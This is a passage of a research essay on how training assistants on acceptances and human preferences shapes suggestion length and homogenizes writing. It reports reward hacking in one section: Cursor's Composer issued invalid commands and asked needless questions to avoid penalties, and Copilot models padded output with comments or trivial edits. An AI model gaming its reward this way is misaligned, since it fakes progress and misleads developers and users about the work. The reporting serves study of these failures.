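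Smart Compose provides evidence in the other direction. For each user, Chen and colleagues trained a small personal model on the emails that the person had sent over the past few months. It estimated the next word from the few words before it, and the assistant blended its predictions with those of the model that everyone shared:

$$P_{\text{final}} = \alpha P_{\text{personal}} + (1-\alpha)P_{\text{global}}.$$

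If the shared model gives "brilliant" a probability of 5% at some point and the personal model gives it 50%, giving the personal model a weight of 0.4 produces a blended probability of 23%. That weight did best in tests on past emails. With lower weights, suggestions failed to reflect people's habits, and with higher weights, they relied too heavily on the crude personal model. In one test account, the shared model completed "Will this work for sm" with "all group?" while the blend completed it with "artcompose?"

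After launch, users' click rate on suggestions rose by about 6% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 20% to about 21%. People accepted more suggestions when the assistant sounded more like them, so a company that wants acceptances has some reason to preserve differences between writers. But the gain was small, and it does not show whether users' emails stayed more distinct. The best setting still gave the shared model more than half of the weight.

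### Training the model on acceptances

Cursor Tab, an assistant that predicts a programmer's next edit, is the clearest public case of acceptances changing the model itself. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor's engineers considered a separate filter like Copilot's but preferred to train the model not to produce suggestions that people would reject.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

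$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward will make a suggestion above that threshold and none below it. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise the threshold to 40%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The reward can't tell engineers directly how to adjust a model, because they have no formula for how users will respond. Policy gradient methods get around this by trial and error. The model takes actions partly at random, users respond, and an algorithm makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. In symbols, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters θ is

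$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or silence), *R* is the reward, and π is the probability that the model takes that action. The calculation requires only the reward that followed and the model's own probabilities.

Suppose the model makes a suggestion that users accept 10% of the time. Showing it 100 times brings 10 rewards of 0.75 and 90 of −0.25, for a total of −15. The updates make the suggestion less likely, so the model more often shows nothing or suggests something else. If users accept it 60% of the time, the total is +35 and the model makes it more often.

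The average on the right of the equation is over the current model's actions, so the method needs new data after each update. If the new version makes a suggestion that the old one never made, the old log contains no evidence about whether people want it. Cursor therefore released each new version to users and collected their responses before the next update, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming they used the assistant as much. The main gain was fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate had been 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 700 to 487 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made.

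GitHub has also applied reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes policy gradients, to Copilot's completion model. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software that trains a code completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions, then compares acceptance rates to decide whether to release the new version.

### How Cursor's coding agent exploited its reward

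In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor says it collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions, turns people's responses into rewards, and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours. In a randomized comparison, the number of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Those measures are closer to retention than to acceptance.

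The engineers also disclosed two ways in which training had raised the reward without improving the product. In one case, they had been discarding training examples with invalid commands. Composer has to issue commands in a fixed format to read a file or run a program, and it learned to issue invalid ones on hard tasks because doing so avoided the penalty for failing. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

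The other exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. Edits would have become much rarer if the engineers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. A prose assistant that loses points for rejected edits could have the same problem, since it can avoid rejections by suggesting fewer edits.

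Cursor argues that such exploits are less likely to last when the users are real, because people who want to get work done will complain, and each complaint helps engineers find the fault. This argument is convincing for failures that users notice, such as code that never gets written, but much less so for homogenization. A writer who accepts an adequate but bland sentence has no reason to complain, and in the experiments on slanted assistants, most people did not notice that the suggestions were unbalanced.

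### Learning from edits

An edit shows what the person wanted instead, which an acceptance or a rejection does not. Suppose an assistant drafts "I am writing to inform you that the report is late" and the writer changes it to "Sorry, the report's late." *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers can use that change. They can train the model to produce the edited text, treat the pair as a preference for the edited version over the draft, or count the changed words and train the model to reduce that number.

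People often fix only the worst problems in a draft, so a model that imitates their final text will learn to write half-fixed drafts. Preference training needs only the direction of the improvement, but it may fail if the edits cover too narrow a range of cases. The researchers tested both methods and a combination of them. They also tried a system that starts with all the trained models and gradually shifts to the one whose drafts need the fewest edits. They left out the cost method because it was hard to implement.

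A language model simulated the user in these tests. It edited drafts to match a hidden list of preferences for each type of document, such as "professional greeting and closing." For the training data, a thorough editor applied the whole list and a partial editor applied only some of it. All the final tests used a thorough editor. The table gives the average number of word changes per word of draft, which can exceed one because the editor can add text.

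| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combine both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Shift to the best model | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

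Imitation worked much better with thorough editors than with partial ones, as the theory predicted. Preference training did best on emails, but when it learned from thorough editors, it produced worse summaries than no training did. The two mixed approaches avoided the worst failures. This is promising, but the simulated users edit every draft until it meets their preferences, and real people often don't.

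In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of replying to email on phones, people did not edit 92% of the sentence suggestions they accepted. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers switched their main analysis from how much people changed to whether they changed anything. The method of Misra and colleagues, which learns from edits, treats an unedited draft as perfect. If the writer merely found the draft good enough, training on edits will reinforce the same text that training on acceptances would.

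Training on people's edits can also teach a model to add information it has no evidence for. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 clinical notes that software had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% contained an addition that the software's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor may add a new test result that nobody mentioned in the recorded conversation, and a model trained on the corrected note learns to supply test results it has not seen.

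Real edits of this kind aren't public, so the researchers simulated them on drafts of hospital summaries, guided by summaries that clinicians had written. Training three small models on all the edits made their summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. One model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale. Removing edits that the records didn't support before training largely prevented the loss of accuracy and kept much of the gain in similarity.

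A stricter filter also removed "personal" edits, such as a clinician's preference for bullet points or abbreviations. This makes sense for a shared model, because one doctor's habits would be noise to another, but it also keeps the model from learning what distinguishes one writer from the next. The personal edits may have been worth keeping, because the summaries matched the clinicians' own more closely when the researchers removed only the unsupported edits. The program that sorted edits into personal and general also agreed with experts in only 13 of 25 cases. Jeong and colleagues suggest using personal edits to adapt models to local settings instead of discarding them.

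### What makers of prose assistants have disclosed

No major maker of prose assistants appears to have published anything like Cursor's account. Google comes closest, with its papers on Smart Reply and Smart Compose, but those describe systems from 2016 to 2019. *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, a help page with Google's current policy, says the company may use actions such as accepting or rejecting spelling suggestions to improve features like spell check and autocomplete. Google also promises there that Gemini, the model behind its drafting tools, does not train on the content of people's emails and documents. The wording leaves open whether an accepted Gemini draft counts as content or as an action. People who join a separate program for experimental features agree that Google may also use their changes to generated text, along with data on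 how they use the features, to develop machine learning.

Grammarly, which suggests corrections and rewrites, has disclosed that it collects data on which suggestions users accept. It tells customers that their interactions help its team "discover which suggestions are useful" but does not explain how it uses this data.

Grammarly users can stop the company from training on their writing, but according to its *Product Improvement and Training Control*, it may still collect the "types of suggestions accepted" and use them for training. Acceptances could therefore shape the product even for people who have opted out of sharing their text.

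Microsoft has disclosed less. According to the trade site Petri, the company reported around 2020 that people accepted nearly 50% of the text Outlook suggested. Microsoft researchers compared prediction models for email and chat by match rate, which checks predictions against text people have already written. Microsoft has told users of text predictions in Word and Outlook that it does not store their text, and that nobody sees it, unless they donate it as feedback. It is hard to find a public statement on whether acceptances train those predictions or Copilot, the company's drafting assistant in Word.

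Developers have trained a chatbot on users' emoji reactions, but judging a reply is different from choosing to put it in one's own text. It is not publicly known whether Google, Grammarly or Microsoft rewards a prose model for accepted suggestions.

The data available for such training may also be changing. Collab365's *Word and Outlook turn text predictions off by default* reports that Microsoft is turning off text predictions by default in most versions of Word and some versions of Outlook. Any acceptances Microsoft collects there will increasingly come from people who chose to have suggestions, and they probably accept more of them than the average writer would.

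## Why maximizing acceptance favours short and common suggestions

We can work out which suggestions the acceptance rate favors without knowing what the makers of prose assistants reward, and we can check the answer against live tests of code completion and short suggested replies to messages. GitHub optimized its code completion for acceptance, and engineers at Google and Microsoft compared designs for suggested replies by how often users clicked.

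### Length and the acceptance rate

Suppose an assistant gets each word right with a probability of 0.9, and a writer accepts a suggestion only if every word is right. The writer will accept a one-word suggestion 90% of the time and a ten-word suggestion about 35% of the time, since 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.35. But the longer suggestion supplies ten words whenever it succeeds. On average, a suggestion of *n* words supplies

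$$n \times 0.9^{n}$$

words of accepted text, which is 0.9 for one word and about 3.5 for ten.

Reading a suggestion takes time too. Suppose typing a word takes one second, noticing a suggestion takes half a second, and reading it takes another 0.2 seconds per word.

| Words in the suggestion | Acceptance rate | Accepted words per suggestion | Seconds saved per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **90%** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
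| 3 | 73% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 53% | 3.2 | **1.5** |
| 10 | 35% | **3.5** | 1.0 |
| 20 | 12% | 2.4 | −2.1 |

A team would choose suggestions of one word if it judged by acceptance rate, six words if it judged by time, and ten if it judged by accepted text. The measures would still disagree even with a better model. If each word were right 98% of the time, suggestions of about 50 words would supply the most text, but one-word suggestions would still have the highest acceptance rate. Smart Compose's match rates show the same pattern. They are 85% for one word and 32% for five, which works out to 0.85 matched words per one-word suggestion and 1.6 per five-word suggestion.

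An assistant could also raise its acceptance rate by splitting a good suggestion into pieces. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the first line of a suggested program is more likely to be right than the whole program, so maximizing acceptance favours offering one line at a time. In the example above, offering a ten-word sentence word by word would raise the rate from 35% to 90%, but the writer would have to make ten decisions instead of one.

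The researchers tested this idea with a simpler version of their acceptance predictor, which used only the existing code and the suggestion. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it picked the accepted one about 70% of the time. They took 164 programming problems, each with a written description and a correct solution, typically seven lines long, and had the predictor score every possible beginning of each solution, from the first token to the complete program. Every candidate matched the correct solution up to the point where it stopped, so a short one had no advantage in accuracy, and the ideal choice was the complete program.

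When the model was given only the problem description, its top suggestion was about equally likely to be any length. When it was also given the first one, two or three lines of the solution, its top suggestion was often a fragment. For more than 60 of the 164 problems, the top suggestion was in the shortest fifth of the possible lengths, compared with about 33 expected by chance. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token.

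This is suggestive evidence of a bias toward short suggestions, but no programmer saw the fragments. The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, and Mozannar and colleagues note that many of those may have been short. The model's numerical representations of code could also have introduced bias.

Other evidence suggests that shorter suggestions are not always accepted more often. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found no significant difference in the number of lines between accepted and rejected suggestions. The programmer's history of accepting suggestions predicted acceptance much better. People may also ignore very short suggestions. In *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026), simulated phone users picked suggestions at a rate of 0.22 when the keyboard put longer words first and 0.15 when it put shorter words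 first, because they could type a short word faster than they could select it. The example above assumes that people accept every correct suggestion, so it leaves out this effect.

The argument also assumes that people must take all of a suggestion or none of it. In *I, Robot?* (2025), the lead author used a personalized communication aid that allowed partial acceptance, and most often took a single word. But in 114 of 153 interactions the author took the whole suggestion, an average of 6.9 words. Partial acceptance makes a long suggestion less risky, because the writer can keep a good beginning and ignore the rest.

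### What happened when Copilot's makers changed the target

GitHub added retained characters to Copilot's goals because it was concerned that acceptance alone favored short, simple suggestions. The newer measure gives more credit to longer suggestions if users keep them. The model GitHub released in 2025 had 20% more retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor, so the two measures can improve together when the model itself gets better. GitHub did not publish figures on how short the earlier suggestions had become, so its account is a warning from people who saw the data rather than a measured effect.

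GitHub's engineers then had the opposite problem. An early version of the new model, trained by reinforcement learning, produced completions that were too long and had too many comments (notes in code for human readers). Comments are an easy way to add length because they don't affect whether the program works. GitHub penalized unnecessary ones. A prose assistant rewarded for the number of characters users keep might similarly pad an email with courtesies that nobody bothers to delete.

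Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes replacing several specialized models with one. The reward came from automatic checks and another AI model's judgments, not directly from users' acceptances, but live tests tracked both acceptances and retained text. In an early test, the engineers replaced the model that completed code at the cursor with a newer one. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 22% and retained characters by 19%.

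The engineers suspected that many of the new model's suggestions were incomplete, so a programmer might accept a promising start, then rewrite or delete it. The engineers therefore trained the model on longer versions of short completions and added a second automatic grader to reject unfinished ones, such as a function's opening line without its body. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters.

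That did not solve the problem. In a live test of the final model, the number of characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. Users accepted 2.9% more suggestions, a difference that could easily be chance, but they also saw 7.7% more, so the acceptance rate probably fell a little. A team that tracked only the number of acceptances would have missed the drop in retained characters. When the engineers also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, that drop shrank to 3.3% and was no longer statistically significant.

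One of those display changes clearly increased how often people accepted suggestions but had little detectable effect on how much suggested code they kept. The editor showed the most immediately relevant part of a suggestion first and then revealed the rest. Turning this off while keeping the same model reduced accepted suggestions by 10.2% but retained characters by only 1.3%, which was within the range of chance. Acceptances fell partly because the editor showed fewer suggestions.

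The engineers also tried a bonus for proposing several edits at once. Models trained with it learned to add meaningless edits, including trivial comments. An AI judge estimated that users would accept 30.7% of the edits from a typical model trained with the bonus, compared with 34.4% without it. The two groups of models also differed in other ways, so the bonus may not explain the whole gap, but the engineers dropped it.

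Filters that hide unpromising suggestions create the same conflict in live use. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of such filters in JetBrains' programming software. Hiding the suggestions that users seemed likely to ignore or reject raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the programming language. The share of users' code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, although these groups had at most 151 people and the falls were not statistically significant. A later test, on about 3,500 people who already had the filter, added a second model that decided whether to generate a suggestion at all. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from suggestions fell by 2.4%, both statistically significant changes. Fewer interruptions may well be worth a small loss of text, but someone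 who tracks only the acceptance rate would not see the loss.

### One suggestion for many kinds of writer

Writers may reject a suggestion of the right length because it doesn't sound like them. An assistant can reduce that risk by suggesting wording that would suit almost anyone. Whether this increases acceptance depends on how much writers differ and how much information the assistant has about them.

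In a hypothetical population, 50% of writers are brisk, 30% are warm and 20% are formal. Writers accept a suggestion in their own style 60% of the time and one in another style 5% of the time. Writers of all three styles accept a generic suggestion 35% of the time. Those who reject a suggestion write the message in their own style.

| What the assistant shows | Brisk writers accept | Warm writers accept | Formal writers accept | Overall acceptance | Messages outside the writer's own style |
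|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk text to everyone | 60% | 5% | 5% | 32.5% | 2.5% |
| Warm text to everyone | 5% | 60% | 5% | 21.5% | 3.5% |
| Generic text to everyone | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Each writer's own style | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

If everyone must see the same suggestion, the generic one has the higher acceptance rate, at 35% against 32.5% for the brisk one. But the generic suggestion leaves 35% of messages outside the writer's own style, compared with 2.5% for the brisk one, which the other writers nearly always reject. An engineer comparing acceptance rates would see an improvement of 2.5 percentage points and could easily miss the fourteenfold increase in messages outside their writer's style.

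Blandness doesn't always win, though. If people accept the generic suggestion only 30% of the time, the brisk one does better, and an assistant that maximizes acceptance will give everyone the majority's style. More generally, if the majority makes up a share *s* of writers and people accept generic text at a rate *g*, the majority's style wins when

$$0.60s + 0.05(1-s) > g.$$

When *g* is 35%, this requires a majority of about 55%. A company whose users already write alike should therefore get more acceptances by suggesting text in their shared style than by suggesting neutral text, but those suggestions would not suit anyone else.

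If the assistant can tell writers apart, matching each writer's style gets more acceptances than either alternative. The same calculation shows that guessing a writer's style gets more acceptances than being generic if the guesses are right more than about 55% of the time. Smart Compose's small gain in clicks from personalization is consistent with this. But if all the brisk writers receive the same brisk sentence, the three groups stay distinct while the people within each group become more alike.

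An assistant that doesn't know the writer can compensate by offering several suggestions at once. If each person considers only the option that suits them best, a brisk and a warm suggestion together get 49% acceptance, slightly more than the 47.5% for a brisk and a generic one. Offering all three styles raises acceptance to 60%, while three versions of the generic sentence would still get only 35%.

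### Tests on suggested replies

Smart Reply is a good test of this reasoning because it had to serve many users with three suggestions from a fixed set of replies. In an example from Kannan and colleagues, the message is "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" Before any adjustment, nine of the model's top ten replies meant yes, such as "I'll be there" and "Yes, I will be there." The penalty on generic replies removed "Yes!" from the top ten, but all ten replies in the new list meant yes.

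The designers allowed only one reply from each group of similar meanings. They also included a refusal when the leading choices contained a yes but no refusal. The final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there," "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." When the engineers switched off both rules and showed the three highest-scoring replies instead, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 20% to 18.5%.

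The model's initial preference for common replies reflected what people write rather than which suggestions they click, so it is not evidence about acceptance. The fall in clicks is better evidence, and it suggests that people accept suggestions more often when they are varied.

The faster model that replaced this one got more clicks when it favored common replies. Henderson and colleagues measured the percentage of times users clicked a suggestion in successive versions of the new system, and compared it with the old system's. The new system's click rate was 67% of the old one's before they added a bonus for common replies and 88% after, an increase of almost a third.

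The bonus partly corrected the new model's excessive preference for specific replies, so this does not show that the blandest reply would do best. With the bonus still in place, better training data and extra information about each email, such as its subject line, then raised the click rate to 104% of the old system's by helping the model match replies to emails more accurately. This second improvement was about half as large as the first in relative terms.

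*Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019) describes a similar combination in Microsoft's Skype. The system already adjusted its scores to suppress very specific replies, and its three suggestions often repeated one another. For a lunch invitation, such a system might offer "Sure," "No problem!" and "Ok," when "Sure," "Sorry I can't" and "What time?" would cover more of the answers a person might want to give. Human judges found that at least two of the three suggestions had the same meaning for 32% of messages. A new method reduced that to 20%, with almost no increase in the share of wrong replies.

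The researchers tested the new method on 10% of Skype's users for two weeks. Clicks rose by 4.7% overall, by 10.3% for the second suggestion and by 6.7% for the third, with no significant change for the first. This matches the three-style example, where the first place goes to the reply with the broadest appeal and the other replies gain from being different. Microsoft switched all Skype users to the new method and saw similar gains with email replies in Outlook.

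Even when the three suggestions differ, however, many writers can still end up sending the same reply. "Sure," "Sorry I can't" and "What time?" have different meanings, but any of them could come from anyone. The new method gives people a wider choice of answers, so someone who wants to decline an invitation is less likely to accept it because declining takes more typing, but it doesn't give them more ways to word a refusal. If a million people turn down lunch by clicking the same suggestion, their refusals will be identical, and the suggestion will be a success as measured by click rate.

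### The missing test on longer prose

Replies of a few words leave little room for style, so the results may not carry over to paragraphs. As of 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a prose assistant on acceptances and then measured whether its sentences became shorter or blander.

Recent work on prose has mostly tried to predict or measure acceptance. *ChaI-TeA* (2024), a benchmark for completing the messages people type to chatbots, shows the same conflict between acceptances and useful text. Single words made up 60% to 70% of accepted completions, but suggesting completions of any length saved more typing than suggesting only single words when the system could offer 100 candidates.

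*MindCopilot* (2026) offers a reason to expect longer suggestions to be bland. It models acceptance as an ordered checklist of reasons to reject a suggestion. Writers dismiss some suggestions almost at once for obvious faults and examine the rest more carefully. A suggestion can be close in meaning to what the writer wants and still fail because it changes an important name or sounds more certain than the writer is. Each specific claim gives the writer another reason to reject the suggestion. If a sentence has an 80% chance of passing each of three checks, for facts, tone and the writer's opinion, it passes all three about half the time. A sentence that expresses no opinion has only the first two checks to pass and succeeds 64% of the time.

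Writers' accounts give some support to the idea that maximizing acceptance favours common suggestions. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues described suggestions as "more like a default," and others treated them as template text they could adapt, which has to be usable but doesn't have to be distinctive. However, people in the same study rejected text that didn't sound like them, so maximizing acceptance would also reward an assistant for learning how they write.

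Maximizing acceptance should favor bland text most when an assistant shows one suggestion at a time, knows little about the writer, and serves people who will tolerate neutral text. It should favor variety when the assistant shows several suggestions or can recognize a writer's habits. Much of today's inline assistance shows a single suggestion, and Gmail's drafting tool for work and school accounts does not tailor its text to the writer. Both conditions favor generic text, if Google optimizes for acceptance at all. Whether maximizing acceptance favors bland text depends on how often people accept a bland sentence compared with one in their own style, and no maker of a prose assistant appears to have published that figure.

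## Whether training on human preferences makes writing uniform

In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same request and choose one. Researchers have studied this choice for years, and it is similar to a writer's choice to accept a suggestion. If raters favor familiar wording, the model will come to favor it too, and people who write with it may end up sounding alike. Most of the evidence concerns chatbots, and none comes from a model trained on accepted suggestions, so it applies to such models only to the extent that writers choose the way raters do.

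### How raters' choices differ from acceptances

Developers usually pay raters to judge answers to other people's requests. Writers judge suggestions for their own messages and know what they want to say, so they are probably stricter about text that is good in general but wrong for them. Raters also read whole answers, while a writer may see only a few words. The writer may accept such a short suggestion only if it matches what they were about to type, which common wording does more often.

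When a rater has to pick between two equally good texts, a slight preference for the familiar can determine the choice. A writer using an assistant only decides whether to accept a suggestion. The company therefore can't tell from an acceptance whether the writer would have preferred something more distinctive, because the assistant may never have offered it.

Users can also notice problems that an outside judge misses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints people made to chatbots in ordinary conversations. They then had AI models revise the faulty answers with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it. When only the revision based on the complaint worked, an AI judge preferred it just 34% of the time. These figures are rough,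 because an AI model also decided which revisions worked, and its ratings agreed only weakly with a person's.

The researchers first set aside about half of the complaints because they didn't apply to everyone who might ask the same question. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Excluding such complaints is sensible for improving a shared model, but it discards information about how users differ.

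### How a taste for familiar text could narrow a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and base it on psychological research, which finds that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. To measure how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a base model gives it. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions or please raters. The reward for an answer *y* to a request *x* is then

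$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where the first term is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the base model's probability, and α is the strength of the bias. The full equation also has a noise term that is the same for every answer to a request, so it doesn't affect which answer wins.

Developers don't usually maximize this reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, with a weight of β. A standard result gives the best possible model under that rule: it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β). Substituting the reward gives

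$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If raters prefer typical text at all, α is positive and the power γ is above one. Suppose two openings for a thank-you note are equally useful, and the base model writes the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If α equals β, the power is two. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum gives about 69% and 31%. At a power of five, the split would be 88% to 12%. The chance that two people asking for a note get the same opening rises from 52% with the base model to 57% at a power of two and 79% at a power of five.

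The power makes the more likely of two equally good texts even more common, but it never changes which one is more likely. Typicality bias therefore has a limited effect on an assistant like Smart Compose, which shows only its top candidate. Such an assistant would have suggested the first opening every time even without preference training. The bias matters more for chatbots and drafting tools that choose their words partly at random.

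*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These estimates can't be substituted directly into the formula for γ, because they are based on probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer.

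Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, organization or tone, and people may prefer the more typical one because it is better written. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which text sampled to be improbable was often defective, and in which making a model more random increased incoherence more than novelty. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reasonable dislike of bad writing. A model trained on those ratings would still learn to avoid unusual text, even when it is good.

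### Diversity before and after training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, provided early evidence that preference training narrows a model's output. The researchers tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference training that uses a reward model, on two base models with summarization and instruction-following tasks. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar requests better than models trained only on example answers, but their answers were significantly less varied.

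*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a later test on an open model, OLMo 2. Diversity fell after each stage of training, which used example answers, then preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning. The researchers had registered their predictions of these declines in advance.

The size of each loss depends heavily on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a newer model in the same series. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

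| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| General assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | **93%** |

The reasoning model lost most of its diversity before any preference training, when it was trained on 2.3 million examples written by just two AI models. The general assistant started from that model and was trained on a broader set of examples, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Preference training then removed much of the regained diversity. Some of the preference pairs came from an AI judge, so the 23-point loss doesn't reflect human preferences alone.

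Models trained without the examples and preference pairs kept nearly all of their diversity, but they were rewarded for tasks such as math and code. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for stories by the two fully trained models.

Example answers can also teach a model a specific cliché. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stock story, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. But the same paper cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. Preference training is therefore a plausible cause of uniformity, but how much it contributes varies by model.

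A model can learn to tell similar stories in different words, so greater variety in wording can hide a loss of variety in meaning. On story prompts, the lexical diversity of the Olmo reasoning model's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### How alike different models are

Writers who use different companies' models may still end up writing alike, because the models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average semantic similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe an iPhone case, models from two companies both wrote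 "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues gave a baseline of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs respond to different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with random pairs implies.

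Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined 2,150 of the original metaphors about time, from 43 models, and found that 90% compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity and might choose it nearly as often as the models did. The researchers tried to check this by collecting answers from people online, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

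In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave 102 people and 22 models three verbal tests of creativity: thinking of new uses for everyday objects, writing a chain of associated words, and listing ten unrelated nouns. Individually, the models did about as well as people, but their answers were much more alike than the people's. An earlier version of the paper, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), explains that the researchers used short lists so that a shared prose style wouldn't inflate the similarity. Their statistical tests included only one model from each of seven families, so the result doesn't come from counting several versions of the same model.

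That is good evidence that models resemble one another, but not that preference training caused the resemblance. As Dolan (2026) notes in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, the researchers tested only commercial models that had been through such training, and base models might behave differently.

Jiang and colleagues looked for a possible cause in the reward models. They gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores from six reward models. The scores matched the ratings less closely among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of those answers higher anyway, training will favor it, even if the raters did not prefer familiar text. Part of the weaker match was inevitable, though, because similar ratings leave less variation to predict.

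### Whether a narrow model makes people's essays more alike

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether a model's narrowness carries over into human writing. They hired 38 experienced writers, all native English speakers in the United States, to write short opinion essays on ten topics, such as whether schools should teach mindfulness. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten per topic in each condition.

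Writers pressed tab to see five possible continuations. They had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject all of them. Both models used the same randomness settings. The researchers then had another model summarize each essay as a list of main points and compared the lists for essays on the same topic. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two lists share in the same order.

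| | Alone | Base model | Feedback-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that led to an acceptance | – | 71% | 70% |
| Share of text from the model | – | 36% | 32% |
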